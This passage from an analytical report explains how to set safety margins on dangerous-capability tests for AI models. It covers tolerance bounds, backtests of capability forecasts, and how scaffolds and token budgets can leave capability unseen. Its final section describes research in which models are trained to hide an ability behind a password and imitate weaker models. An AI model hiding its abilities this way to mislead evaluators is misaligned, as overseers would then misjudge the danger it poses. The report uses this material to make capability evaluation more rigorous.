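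*ē* + *k* · *s* ≥ *μ* + 1.645*σ*

holds in 95% of records, where *μ* and *σ* are the true average and standard deviation. To compute it, statisticians take the 95% quantile of a noncentral *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom and noncentrality 1.645√*n*, and divide by √*n*. As the record grows, the estimates improve and *k* falls towards 1.645.

None of this helps if the errors have a heavier tail than a normal distribution. With a very long record of the long-tailed errors from Bova and colleagues' model, a margin that assumes normal errors and is meant to cover 95% of them would cover only 93%. With a margin meant to cover 99%, the laboratory would miss 3.6% of models instead of the planned 1%. More data makes the laboratory surer of a margin that is too small. In short records, the large tolerance factor partly hides the problem.

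Twenty errors are too few to show whether the tail is normal. In the invented record, the lowest error is 1.5 standard deviations below the average and the highest is 2.3 above it, which could be the start of a long upper tail or luck. Wilks' method, which assumes nothing about the distribution's shape, gives 64% confidence that a margin of 15 will cover 95% of future errors. If errors are normal, a margin of 15.8 gives 95% confidence. Almost all of that extra confidence comes from assuming normality rather than from the additional 0.8 points.

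### Average coverage or confidence in one margin

The normal method, like the conformal method, can give average coverage. In the 1952 US National Bureau of Standards report *Confidence and Tolerance Intervals for the Normal Distribution*, Proschan distinguishes limits that contain a given share of a population "on the average" from limits that contain at least that share with a stated confidence. In one example, a manufacturer measures 40 electron tubes and wants a value that 99% of all tubes will, on average, fall below. The factor is 2.455, only slightly above the 2.326 that would apply if the true average and spread were known.

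Proschan also gives a proof of Paulson's theorem, which implies that a limit with a 95% chance of covering one future observation is the same as a limit that covers 95% of the population on average. This is why a conformal bound, which concerns the next model, guarantees average coverage and nothing more. For the twenty errors, the margins are:

| Method | 90% coverage | 95% coverage |
|---|---|---|
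| Split conformal (average) | 12 | 15 |
| Normal (average) | 10.3 | 12.4 |
| Wilks (95% confidence) | none | none |
| Normal (95% confidence) | 13.3 | 15.8 |

Average coverage is a reasonable basis for a single decision. The laboratory's risk of wrongly clearing the next model depends on luck in both the record and the model, and the 1-in-21 chance of a miss includes both. Also requiring confidence in the coverage can make the margin too large. Setting the margin at the largest of 59 errors gives 95/95, but it leaves only a 1-in-60 chance that the next error will exceed the margin. That is right for a developer that considers wrongly clearing a model 59 times as bad as wrongly restricting one. A developer that considers it 19 times as bad would restrict more models than it meant to.

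A regulator is in a different position because it would write one margin into a rule and apply it to many models. Suppose it takes the largest of twenty errors and uses it for the next 30 models. Averaged over all the records it might have collected, it can expect 1.4 misses. But if its record is among the one in eight for which coverage is below 90%, it should expect more than three, and every developer that follows the rule will have the same faulty margin. The regulator should therefore ask for confidence in the particular margin, as nuclear regulation commonly does. Sandia National Laboratories' summary of *Wilks' formula applied to computational tools* (2019) attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity and its fit with "established regulatory frameworks".

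Hulsman shows that any margin that meets the 95/95 guarantee also has average coverage of at least 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The reverse implication is weaker. Vovk derives the confidence that a conformal margin provides, in an exact binomial form and in a form that is easier to compute. The easier form is crude and requires well over 599 past errors for 95/95, so a developer with a short record should use the exact one.

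Developers with short records may also want to skip the split, fit a trend to all their models, and measure the errors by leaving out one model at a time. *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* (2022) noted that finite-sample guarantees about the particular record were known only for split conformal prediction. Leave-one-out errors can still be informative, but a regulator shouldn't assume that they justify the same confidence as errors from a split.

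### Why a root-mean-square error is not enough

Forecasters often summarize their accuracy in a single number, the root-mean-square error (RMSE). To compute it, they square each error, average the squares and take the square root. For the twenty errors, the RMSE is exactly 6.0 points. The RMSE is useful for comparing two forecasting methods, but it isn't enough on its own to work out a one-sided margin.

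The RMSE ignores the direction of errors because it squares them. If every error in the record had the opposite sign, the RMSE would still be 6.0, but the largest underestimate would be 5 points instead of 15. The conformal 95% margin would also fall from 15 points to 5. With that margin added, a model scoring 44% would come to 49% and pass a 50% threshold, but with the margin from the real record it comes to 59% and fails.

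The RMSE also combines bias and spread. Its square is the square of the average error plus the variance, which here is 9 + 27 = 36. A test that underestimated every model by exactly 6 points would have the same RMSE and need a margin of 6. If it overestimated every model by 6 points instead, the margin would be −6, and the tester could safely subtract 6 points from each score. If the errors were normal with an average of zero and the same RMSE, the 95% quantile would be 9.9.

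The RMSE also doesn't show how large the worst errors are. Nineteen perfect estimates and one underestimate of 26.8 points give the same RMSE of 6.0, but the conformal 95% margin for that record is 26.8 points. Records of twenty errors with the same RMSE can therefore give margins anywhere from −6 to almost 27 points.

Someone who has only the RMSE can still compute a worst case. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of an error of *t* or more is at most RMSE²/*t*², whatever the distribution. Setting this bound to 5% gives a margin of 4.5 times the RMSE, or 26.8 points, and 99% coverage requires a margin of ten times the RMSE. Both margins assume that the published RMSE is the true long-run value, but it comes from a small sample and may be too low. With a threshold of 50%, a developer using the 26.8-point margin would have to restrict any model that scored above 23%, although the signed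 errors would have let the developer clear models scoring up to 35%.

Developers and forecasters should publish each error with its sign, in the order they tested the models. They should also state the reference effort behind each "true" value and whether they used the model to develop the method. Anyone can then compute a margin that reflects how bad each kind of error is for them, and check the record for drift. A developer that doesn't want to reveal results for individual models could publish the number of models and the few largest underestimates, since the conformal and Wilks margins for a danger test depend only on these. It would also need to publish the largest overestimates for people deciding whether a model is good enough to rely on.

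## How far forecasts of model capability have missed

A developer planning safeguards for a model it has not built yet needs to forecast the model's capabilities, and the margin on that forecast should reflect how far earlier forecasts missed. Calculating the margin requires the size and direction of each error, which forecasters rarely publish. Several records still contain enough information to work out how large the errors were, and some also show their direction.

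An early study, David Owen's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), predicted scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, from the amount of computation used to train each model. According to Pimpale and colleagues, Owen could predict the aggregate score but not the scores on individual tasks. When he extrapolated to ten times more computation, his forecasts missed by an average of 6 percentage points on the aggregate and 18 on a single task. If such errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero, the one-sided 95% margins are about 12 and 37 points. A danger threshold usually concerns one narrow skill, so the larger margin is probably more relevant.

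### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues backtested six forecasting methods, using only data from before a certain date to predict later results that were already known. They took 38 models with scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions, and divided them by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on.

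The two simplest methods draw an S-shaped curve straight from a model's release date, or from its training computation, to its benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability. One such measure is the first principal component, the weighted combination of benchmark scores that best captures the differences between models. Another is a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two answers and choose the better one. The route from date through Elo has two steps:

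Elo = *a*₁ + *b*₁ · date

score = σ(*a*₂ + *b*₂ · Elo)

Here σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)), which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1, and the forecaster estimates the four constants from past models. Pimpale and colleagues fitted the first line only to frontier models, those that no earlier model had beaten, and they counted errors only on frontier models. The root-mean-square errors, in percentage points, were:

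| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training computation | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

If the errors average zero and follow a normal distribution, the 95% margin is 1.645 times the figure in the table. That gives 13.5 points for the most accurate method and 15.6 points for the method that predicts Elo from date and then the score from Elo. Pimpale and colleagues used the Elo method for their real forecasts because almost every frontier model had a public Elo rating.

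A margin of 16 points is probably too small. The published errors have no sign, so nobody can tell from them whether the average error was zero. Without any assumption about the distribution, the margin would be 42 points. The lowest error among six methods is also partly luck. Pimpale and colleagues warn that there are few frontier models and that some of their test windows were only two months long, so they had little evidence about longer forecasts.

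The paper's final forecasts looked much further ahead than its tests had. The newest model in its own agent tests was OpenAI's o1, from December 2024, and it forecast scores for January 2026. If errors grow with the square root of time, as in a random walk, a 16-point margin that is right for two months has to be about 38 points for twelve. Some test windows were longer than two months, so 38 may be too much.

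### The January 2026 forecasts

These forecasts concerned agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps. Besides Cybench, Pimpale and colleagues forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems in which a model must fix a reported bug in real software. For the low forecasts, they ran 17 models in a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, and limited each attempt to 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high forecasts, they added leaderboard scores, which can be far higher for the same model (62.2% against 33% in one case).

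The forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were 54% with the simple scaffold and 87% with the best public ones. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 reports 80.9% for that model, 77.9% for OpenAI's best entry and 76.2% for Gemini 3 Pro. The 80.9% was probably still the record in January 2026. An incomplete list of dated results, *SWE-bench Verified* (There's AI For That), has nothing higher until April 2026, and GPT‑5.3 Codex, which has 85% in insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), was released in February. The higher forecast was therefore about 6 points too high.

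The task sets match closely here. Anthropic ran all 500 problems, and the scores that Pimpale and colleagues published are fractions of 498, 499 or 500. (Some of the benchmark's tests are themselves faulty, but both sides used the same ones.)

Nobody seems to have rerun the simple scaffold on the models of January 2026, so the low forecast can only be checked roughly. The SWE-bench leaderboard has a category in which every model gets just a command line and a basic loop. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 led that category with 76.8%, 23 points above the forecast. That set-up has fewer tools than the one Pimpale and colleagues used, so better tools can't explain the difference.

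Cybench is harder to score because Anthropic left out some of its 40 tasks, whereas the results from Pimpale and colleagues are all multiples of 1/40 and so fit the full set. Anthropic's security researchers reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, solved 76.5% of 37 tasks when it had ten attempts at each. If it would have failed all three missing tasks, its score on the full set would be 70.8%. *Cybench*, a page of notes on Anthropic's later results, gives Claude Opus 4.5 89% in a single attempt on 35 tasks, or 78% if it would have failed the other five. With these lower figures as one end of the range, the errors are:

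| Forecast for January 2026 | Predicted | Score for comparison | Error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best public scaffolds | 87% | 80.9% (Opus 4.5) | −6.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple scaffold | 54% | 76.8% (Opus 4.5, command line only) | +22.8 |
| Cybench, best public scaffolds | 66% | 76.5% (Sonnet 4.5, ten attempts) | +4.8 to +10.5 |
| Cybench, simple scaffold | 55% | 89% (Opus 4.5, one attempt) | +22.9 to +34.0 |

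The last row is the weakest because Anthropic may not have published the 89% by January 2026, although the model was available by then, and the scaffold may not have been simple. If the 89% counts as a public result for January, the error in the third row also rises, to between 12 and 23 points.

The 16-point margin from the backtest would have covered both high forecasts, at least with Sonnet 4.5 as the comparison for Cybench. For SWE-bench Verified, any score would have been covered, since 87% plus 16 points is more than 100%. The margin would have been too small for both low forecasts, even under the most favorable assumption about the missing tasks. All four errors come from one method checked against two models from one company, so they are not a much better basis for setting a margin than a single error. Even if they were exchangeable with future errors, a margin equal to the largest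 of them, 34 points, would have only an 80% probability of covering the next one.

The low forecasts missed by so much partly because the scaffold, the software around the model, came to matter less. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best public scaffolds to score 33 points higher than the simple one on SWE-bench Verified, but for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's result and the result with a bare command line differed by only 4 points. They didn't account for models computing longer before answering, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% with extended thinking off and 80.6% with it on. A likelier cause is that developers had begun to train models specifically to work as agents, so the models needed less help from the scaffold.

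Pimpale and colleagues also forecast that, with the best public scaffolds, the top score on SWE-bench Verified would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. insidejob lists Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, at 93.9%. So the forecast was 6 points too high in January and roughly right, or slightly too low, three months later. Because the forecast follows a smooth curve while the record stays flat for months and then jumps, part of any such error depends on which day the forecaster chose for the comparison.

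The forecast date for 90% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple scaffold was January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) shows three models above 96% with a simple agent by 1 September 2026, at least sixteen months early. Progress on Cybench was also faster than expected. The forecast date for 90% was December 2026, with an interval starting in April 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, solved all 35 tasks that Anthropic ran, in every trial. If it could also solve one of the five tasks that Anthropic didn't run, it reached 90% of the full set before the interval began.

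### Boundaries tested on the next period

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, predicted an upper limit instead of a best guess, which is closer to what a danger decision needs. They asked how well models score after fine-tuning, given the computation that went into their first and largest stage of training. For each amount of computation they estimated the score that 98% of models stay at or below. Their curve has the form

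*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*g* + *hz*)

where *z* is the logarithm of the computation and *h* cannot be negative, so more computation never lowers the limit. They fitted it with a smoothed version of the pinball loss at the 98% quantile, which makes a point of score above the curve 49 times as costly as a point below it.

To test whether the limits hold over time, they divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods, the first running up to June 2024 and the other three covering one quarter each up to March 2025. They fitted a curve to each period and counted how many models in the next one stayed under it.

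On four of the six benchmarks, mostly tests of knowledge and general reasoning, coverage stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This is a loose standard, because at 96% coverage, 4% of new models exceed the limit, twice the planned 2%. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so the standard only rules out coverage below 96%.

Coverage was off by an average of 2.2 points across all six benchmarks in the next period. It was already off by 1.8 points in the period that supplied the data, so three months added little error. A single limit that ignored computation was off by 3.6 points.

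Mathematics was the main exception, with instruction-following a milder one. When Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to the earliest period, too many later models scored above it. In a second analysis, which tracks model size and time, the fitted limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest competition problems in their mathematics benchmark between the start and end of the data, but only from 15% to 52% on a broad test of knowledge. The exact values at either end depend heavily on the fitted formula, but the contrast between the two benchmarks is large. Underestimates like those in mathematics are the harmful kind of error when deciding whether a model is dangerous.

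The test was also easier than the problem a developer faces. Zhang and colleagues compared the two periods only over the range of computation that both contained, so they never had to extrapolate. A company building the largest model in the world must extrapolate, because no earlier model used as much computation. The leaderboard has thousands of entries, but many are variants of the same few models. In the last quarter, 197 entries started from one small Llama model and 185 from one Qwen model.

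Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models, released between April 2024 and March 2026, that the leaderboard didn't include. The older curves still lay above these models' best scores on most benchmarks. Mathematics was again the main exception, and the limit there had risen mainly among the models with the most computation.

A coverage error doesn't convert directly into score points. For a stable benchmark, a tester could subtract the curve from each score in the latest period and take a conformal quantile of these signed errors. For mathematics scores, this would have failed, because each new period brought larger positive errors than a tester would have expected from the previous one.

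### The cyber trend that kept speeding up

The record that bears most directly on a dangerous capability is AISI's trend in the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete, measured by the time a human expert needs. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT‑5.5 then beat both trends, so either trend, used as a forecast, would have underestimated progress.

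A difference in doubling times produces a growing difference in capability. Over a year, a quantity that doubles every 8 months grows 2.8 times, and one that doubles every 4.7 months grows 5.9 times. A planner who relied on the November estimate would have been about one doubling short after a year, even if the February estimate had been right. The natural margin for such a trend is a factor, here 2.1, rather than a fixed number of points or minutes.

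That factor would not have been enough for the models that followed. AISI estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Seven months of growth would raise that to 29 minutes at the slower rate and 45 minutes at the faster one. GPT‑5.5, released about seven months later, succeeded on every attempt at five of AISI's six tasks of eight hours or more. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the trend, but that could hardly explain the whole difference.

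No one can say how large the error was. AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and the newest models succeed so often that the suite can't show at what task length they would start to fail. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on a little over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

The change in direction is less doubtful. AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024 from METR's data on software tasks, close to AISI's own revised figure. The two organizations use different tasks, though they tested many of the same models.

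### Expert panels and scenarios

People who forecast by judgment have made similar mistakes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good forecasting record). Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) checked some of the forecasts. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the experts 8.6%. Both groups had also underestimated scores on benchmarks of mathematics and general knowledge, the superforecasters by more.

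These are probabilities, so they don't give a margin in points. But a planner who prepared for everything inside the superforecasters' one-sided 95% bound would have been unprepared for the Olympiad result, which fell just inside the experts' bound.

Forecasters who expected very fast progress have overestimated capability. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, forecast that by the middle of 2025 agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified and 65% on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Claude Opus 4.1, one of the strongest models of that summer, came out in August. It scored 74.5% and 44.4% in Anthropic's comparison, 10.5 and 20.6 points below the forecast. Opus 4.5 passed the forecast OSWorld score in November 2025, roughly five months late, and GPT‑5.3 Codex matched the forecast SWE-bench score in February 2026, roughly eight months late.

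A company that had planned to replace staff with agents in mid-2025 based on those numbers would have needed to subtract a margin of about 21 points from the forecast. But when the decision is about danger, a forecast that is too high only brings the safeguards forward by a few months.

### Which way the errors lean

Since 2024, forecasts have tended to underestimate model capability in mathematics, cyber and coding with simple tools. Errors on tests of knowledge have been smaller and less one-sided. The clear overestimates are for agents on SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, from forecasters who either started from the best public scaffolds or already expected very fast progress.

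Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may explain many of the underestimates. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capability index, finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since then, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models.

Extrapolating across such a break would have underestimated GPT‑5 by 13.2 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130.0 on the index in June 2024, and growth of 6 points a year from there gives 136.8 for August 2025, when GPT‑5 came out at 150.0. A new line drawn from o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, through GPT‑5 would have predicted 162.4 for June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5. This close match makes the line look more accurate than it is, because the two models that define it were chosen afterwards and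 Epoch AI's 90% interval for Fable 5 runs from 159.3 to 165.8. Still, the large error came from extrapolating across the break, and a forecast that began after it did well.

If one change in how developers train models produced most of the underestimates, they are closer to one observation than a dozen, and nobody can estimate from one observation how often such changes happen. Adding the average past underestimate to every new forecast would also be a mistake, because a forecaster who has fitted a trend to reasoning models has already allowed for the faster growth and would be counting it twice. There is still reason not to be too confident in the new trend, since AISI's February estimate covered only the period since reasoning models appeared and the next two models still exceeded it.

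A developer can control how far ahead it forecasts. If it assumed a doubling time of 8 months when the true one was 4.7, its forecast would be too low by a factor of 2.1 after a year and 1.2 after three months.

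## How much capability a test can leave unseen

Forecasters check their predictions against later test scores, but those scores can also understate what a model can do. A model that breaks into a test network has shown that it can, but one that fails may still have the ability if its testers gave it too few tokens, a poor prompt or the wrong tools. Testers have measured some shortfalls of this kind that are larger than any of the errors in the January 2026 forecasts.

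### Why the gap goes only one way

With *s(r)* again standing for the score that a model reaches with effort *r*, the error of a test splits into two parts:

*e* = [*s(r\**) − *s(r)*] + [*s(r)* − *ĉ*]

The first bracket is the elicitation gap, and the second contains chance and faulty scoring. Anyone who can apply the reference effort *r\** can also apply less, so *s(r\**) is at least as high as *s(r)* and the gap is never negative. This assumes sound scoring, since a model that cheats can record a success without having the ability. Chance errors average roughly zero over many tests, but elicitation gaps don't, because no negative gaps offset the positive ones.

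Extra effort can still lower the score in a particular run. In a 2024 study, METR found that two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than its own very basic one with the same underlying model. But an attacker who tries both kinds of agent will keep whichever works better, so *r* is best understood as the effort available to someone, not the effort spent on one attempt. Testers can also overestimate the model by doing more than the reference actor could, such as telling the model which of its answers are right.

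Repeating a test reduces chance error but not the amount of capability it leaves unseen. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model AISI tested could complete the attack on its simulated corporate network, The Last Ones, with fewer than 30 million tokens, but that Mythos Preview took over the network in three of ten attempts with 100 million. If a laboratory had capped its runs at 10 million tokens and seen ten failures in ten attempts, its one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate would have been 26%, already lower than the 30% AISI observed. A hundred failures in a hundred attempts would have lowered the bound to 3%, so more testing would have moved it further from the observed rate.

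Testers who count only completed tasks will also record a refusal as a failure. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) recommend testing both the public version of each model and a version that refuses nothing. They surveyed current practice and found that outside evaluators mostly had access only to the public version. Meta tested its models "without guardrails" for cyber capability, but the models still refused some requests.

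### Gaps that testers have measured

METR's 2024 study was an early attempt to measure the gap. It used 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering hard questions with web access. The raw GPT-4 model, before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions, solved 5% of them in a simple scaffold. The version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% in the same scaffold, a gain of 26 points by METR's unrounded figures. METR then raised the score to 38% by adding better tools and prompts, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at every step.

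The last 8 points were not statistically significant, but a margin should still allow for them. If the error bars on the two scores are independent, a one-sided 95% bound on the gain is about 15 points. METR used the same tasks for both scores, so the correct figure is probably a little lower. METR tentatively concluded that it is hard to raise a model's capability dramatically once its developer has trained it well to act as an agent, though it still expected substantial room for improvement. METR also chose tasks partly because agents of that period could solve some of them, which may have inflated the differences.

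Later results suggest that well-trained models can still have large gaps. Pimpale and colleagues compared two SWE-bench Verified scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 33% and 62.2%. They explain that the best scaffolds usually offer more tools or computing time, and often contain knowledge of the benchmark, such as separate prompts for locating the bug, writing tests and retrying.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes an even larger gap on CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark. GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows (a common type of memory error). With a new scaffold from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71% with a single attempt at each, and all of them when it could try repeatedly. With a danger threshold of 50%, the original test would have cleared the model unless the safety margin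 was more than 45 points.

In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on the same day on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% in the organization's standard harness (or scaffold), which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. Astra scored 99.9% in a harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

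The better result also cost less, about $19,000 instead of $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in the second harness Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to none. Testers therefore can't assume that the most expensive run comes closest to a model's true capability.

The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains that the benchmark squares the ratio of human actions to the model's actions. A model that finished every level but took 26% more actions than the human baseline would therefore score about 63%, so the 37 points between Astra's scores don't necessarily mean that it failed 37% of the games in the standard harness.

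An earlier OpenAI model, GPT‑5.6 Sol, had shown a similar jump. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 7.8% officially and 38.3% when OpenAI switched on the same two features. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI claims only a tripling, which implies a starting score of about 13%. The official score may have come from a different set of games, in which case the gain on the same games is closer to 25 points than 30.

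A quantile of these gaps would not be a sound margin. The gaps are measured from different starting points, and some of the weaker set-ups were poor enough that a serious evaluator would have done better. Large gaps are also more likely to be published, since a team whose new scaffold barely improves the score has little to report.

### What larger token budgets reveal

A more systematic study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), is less prone to this selection. It ran six models on five benchmarks with far more tokens than usual, and included AISI's results for The Last Ones and for its short cyber tasks, for a total of seven benchmarks and twelve models. In the main experiment, a model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, and the scaffold replaced earlier parts of a long run with a summary so that the model could keep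 going. Each model ran ten times on every task. In five of those runs, it learned after each answer whether it was right.

The table compares scores at the budget that published evaluations typically use (the top of the range, where there is one) with scores at the budget in this study. The last column shows the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Budget in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
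|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

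McFadyen and colleagues conclude that models have little left to gain on the two software benchmarks. That seems right for SWE-Bench Pro, but the gain on Terminal-Bench was small mainly because its budget rose by little more than a third, and all six models were still improving when they reached the limit. The FrontierMath figure of 11.7 points is uncertain because the study used only twelve of the benchmark's problems, so 11.7 points is less than a problem and a half.

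The baseline token budget matters just as much. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 million and 10 million tokens, so a laboratory that stopped at 1 million would have missed a good deal of capability that typical published budgets already capture.

For cyber tasks there is a rough rule. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, found that every doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points to the success rate. If each doubling adds *b* points, the gap between a test budget *B* and a reference budget *B\** is

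gap ≈ *b* · log₂(*B\**/*B*)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a gain of 25 percentage points over 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points per doubling, so a test at 10 million tokens would still miss about 12 points. This calculation works only while the success rate keeps rising with more tokens, and nobody knows in advance where it will level off.

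AISI finds that agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled human longer, so a token cap also cuts off the longest tasks first. The strongest recent models could complete cyber tasks about 2 hours long with 80% reliability under a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and tasks about 14 hours long under a cap of 50 million. A capped test would therefore be especially likely to underestimate capability when the danger threshold concerns long attacks.

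How a model uses its tokens also affects its success rate. On Humanity's Last Exam, splitting the same total budget among ten separate attempts raised the rate from 42% to 61%, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On FrontierMath, it raised the rate by only 3 points. Letting models submit several answers within a run helped on all five benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, it added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 when they weren't.

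Such gains belong in the estimate if the attacker can recognize a correct answer. A hacker usually can, because an exploit either works or doesn't. Someone trying to culture a pathogen may wait weeks for a result and not know what went wrong. McFadyen and colleagues gave each run credit for its best answer, even if the model later replaced it with a worse one. When they counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks.

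There is also evidence of firmer limits. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) tested ten leading models and found that performance plateaus as runs get longer, and that extra attempts help less than they might because models are poor at choosing the correct one. But it left out methods that compress a long conversation, and McFadyen and colleagues used one throughout, so the results may not conflict.

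### Recorded gaps are only minimum values

To add an elicitation gap to a record of past errors, a tester has to know the model's true capability. In practice, the tester uses the best score anyone has obtained so far. Unless someone has applied the full reference effort, that score is only a lower limit on the model's capability, so the recorded gap may be too small. Statisticians call such a value censored, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a medical trial ends.

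Censoring either makes the margin too small or leaves it unchanged. Suppose the *k*-th smallest true gap in a record is 12 points. Then at least *k* of the true gaps are 12 or less. Each recorded gap is no larger than the true one, so at least *k* recorded gaps are also 12 or less, and the *k*-th smallest recorded gap can't exceed 12. This applies to every rank, and so to every conformal or Wilks margin.

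The shortfall can be large. Suppose a laboratory tests models with 1 million tokens and later retests them with 10 million, while the attackers it worries about could use 100 million. If every doubling of the tokens adds the same number of points, the retest reveals exactly half of each model's gap, so a margin of 12 points should have been 24. The conformal guarantee still holds, but only for the gap between the first test and the laboratory's next retest.

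Medical statisticians have methods that treat a censored entry as "at least 12" instead of "12". These work well when the censored entries are mostly among the small values, but when the largest gaps are censored, they can't recover a high quantile without assuming a shape for the distribution. They also usually require that the reason for stopping be unrelated to how much was left to find, which isn't the case when a laboratory gives up early on models that seem weak.

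A very cautious tester could treat every censored gap as infinite. With twenty past models, a 90% conformal margin equals the 19th smallest gap, so two censored gaps are enough to make it infinite. This approach would make most real records unusable. On AISI's short cyber tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues analyzed were still improving at the 50-million-token limit, so every gap in that record is censored relative to any higher reference budget.

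Testers can at least check whether a curve has flattened. McFadyen and colleagues compare the score *y* at the full budget *B* with the score at half of it:

*g* = [*y(B)* − *y(B/2)*] / log₁₀ 2

This gives the local rate of improvement, *g*, in points per tenfold increase. A curve counts as nearly flat if *g* is below 1. A flat curve is some evidence that more tokens would not help in the same scaffold, but a different scaffold may help a lot. Astra scored less than 63% in one harness at its maximum reasoning effort and 96.7% in another at its minimum. A tester who varied only the reasoning effort in the first harness would have had no sign of what the model could do in the second.

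Censoring and selective publication therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions. A laboratory's complete record of its own tests is subject only to censoring, which is a good reason to retest every model on a schedule, not just those for which someone happens to find a better scaffold.

### Models whose hidden ability is known

Researchers can avoid censoring by hiding an ability of known size in a model and measuring how much of it testers recover. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues did this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) by training models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, the models imitated a much weaker model. A model's score with the password is its true capability, so any shortfall after elicitation without the password is an uncensored measure of what testers missed.

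In the main experiments, they locked models with about 7 billion parameters on four kinds of task: writing code, solving mathematics problems, answering multiple-choice questions and finding faults in code. They then fine-tuned the locked models on worked examples without using the password. For tasks with long answers, a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Examples from one subject often unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password.

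Recovery was incomplete in two cases that matter for dangerous-capability tests. In fault-finding, the models never regained their full ability from the reference examples, probably because they couldn't imitate those examples well. When the examples came from a weaker model that often made mistakes, performance stayed below the known ceiling however many examples the researchers used. Evaluators may also have only weaker examples to work with when a model can do something that no human expert can demonstrate.

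Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, in which training rewards the model for correct answers. This recovered most of the hidden ability in coding and fault-finding, but worked less well for mathematics, where the locked model rarely found a correct answer to learn from.

These results probably make elicitation look easier than it is. The researchers trained the hidden skill into the models deliberately, which may have made it easier to bring out than a naturally hidden one. Small models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock. The method also measures only abilities that some prompt could bring out, not what better tools would add. So the experiments support assuming a small gap for fine-tuning with good examples, but not for a whole evaluation.

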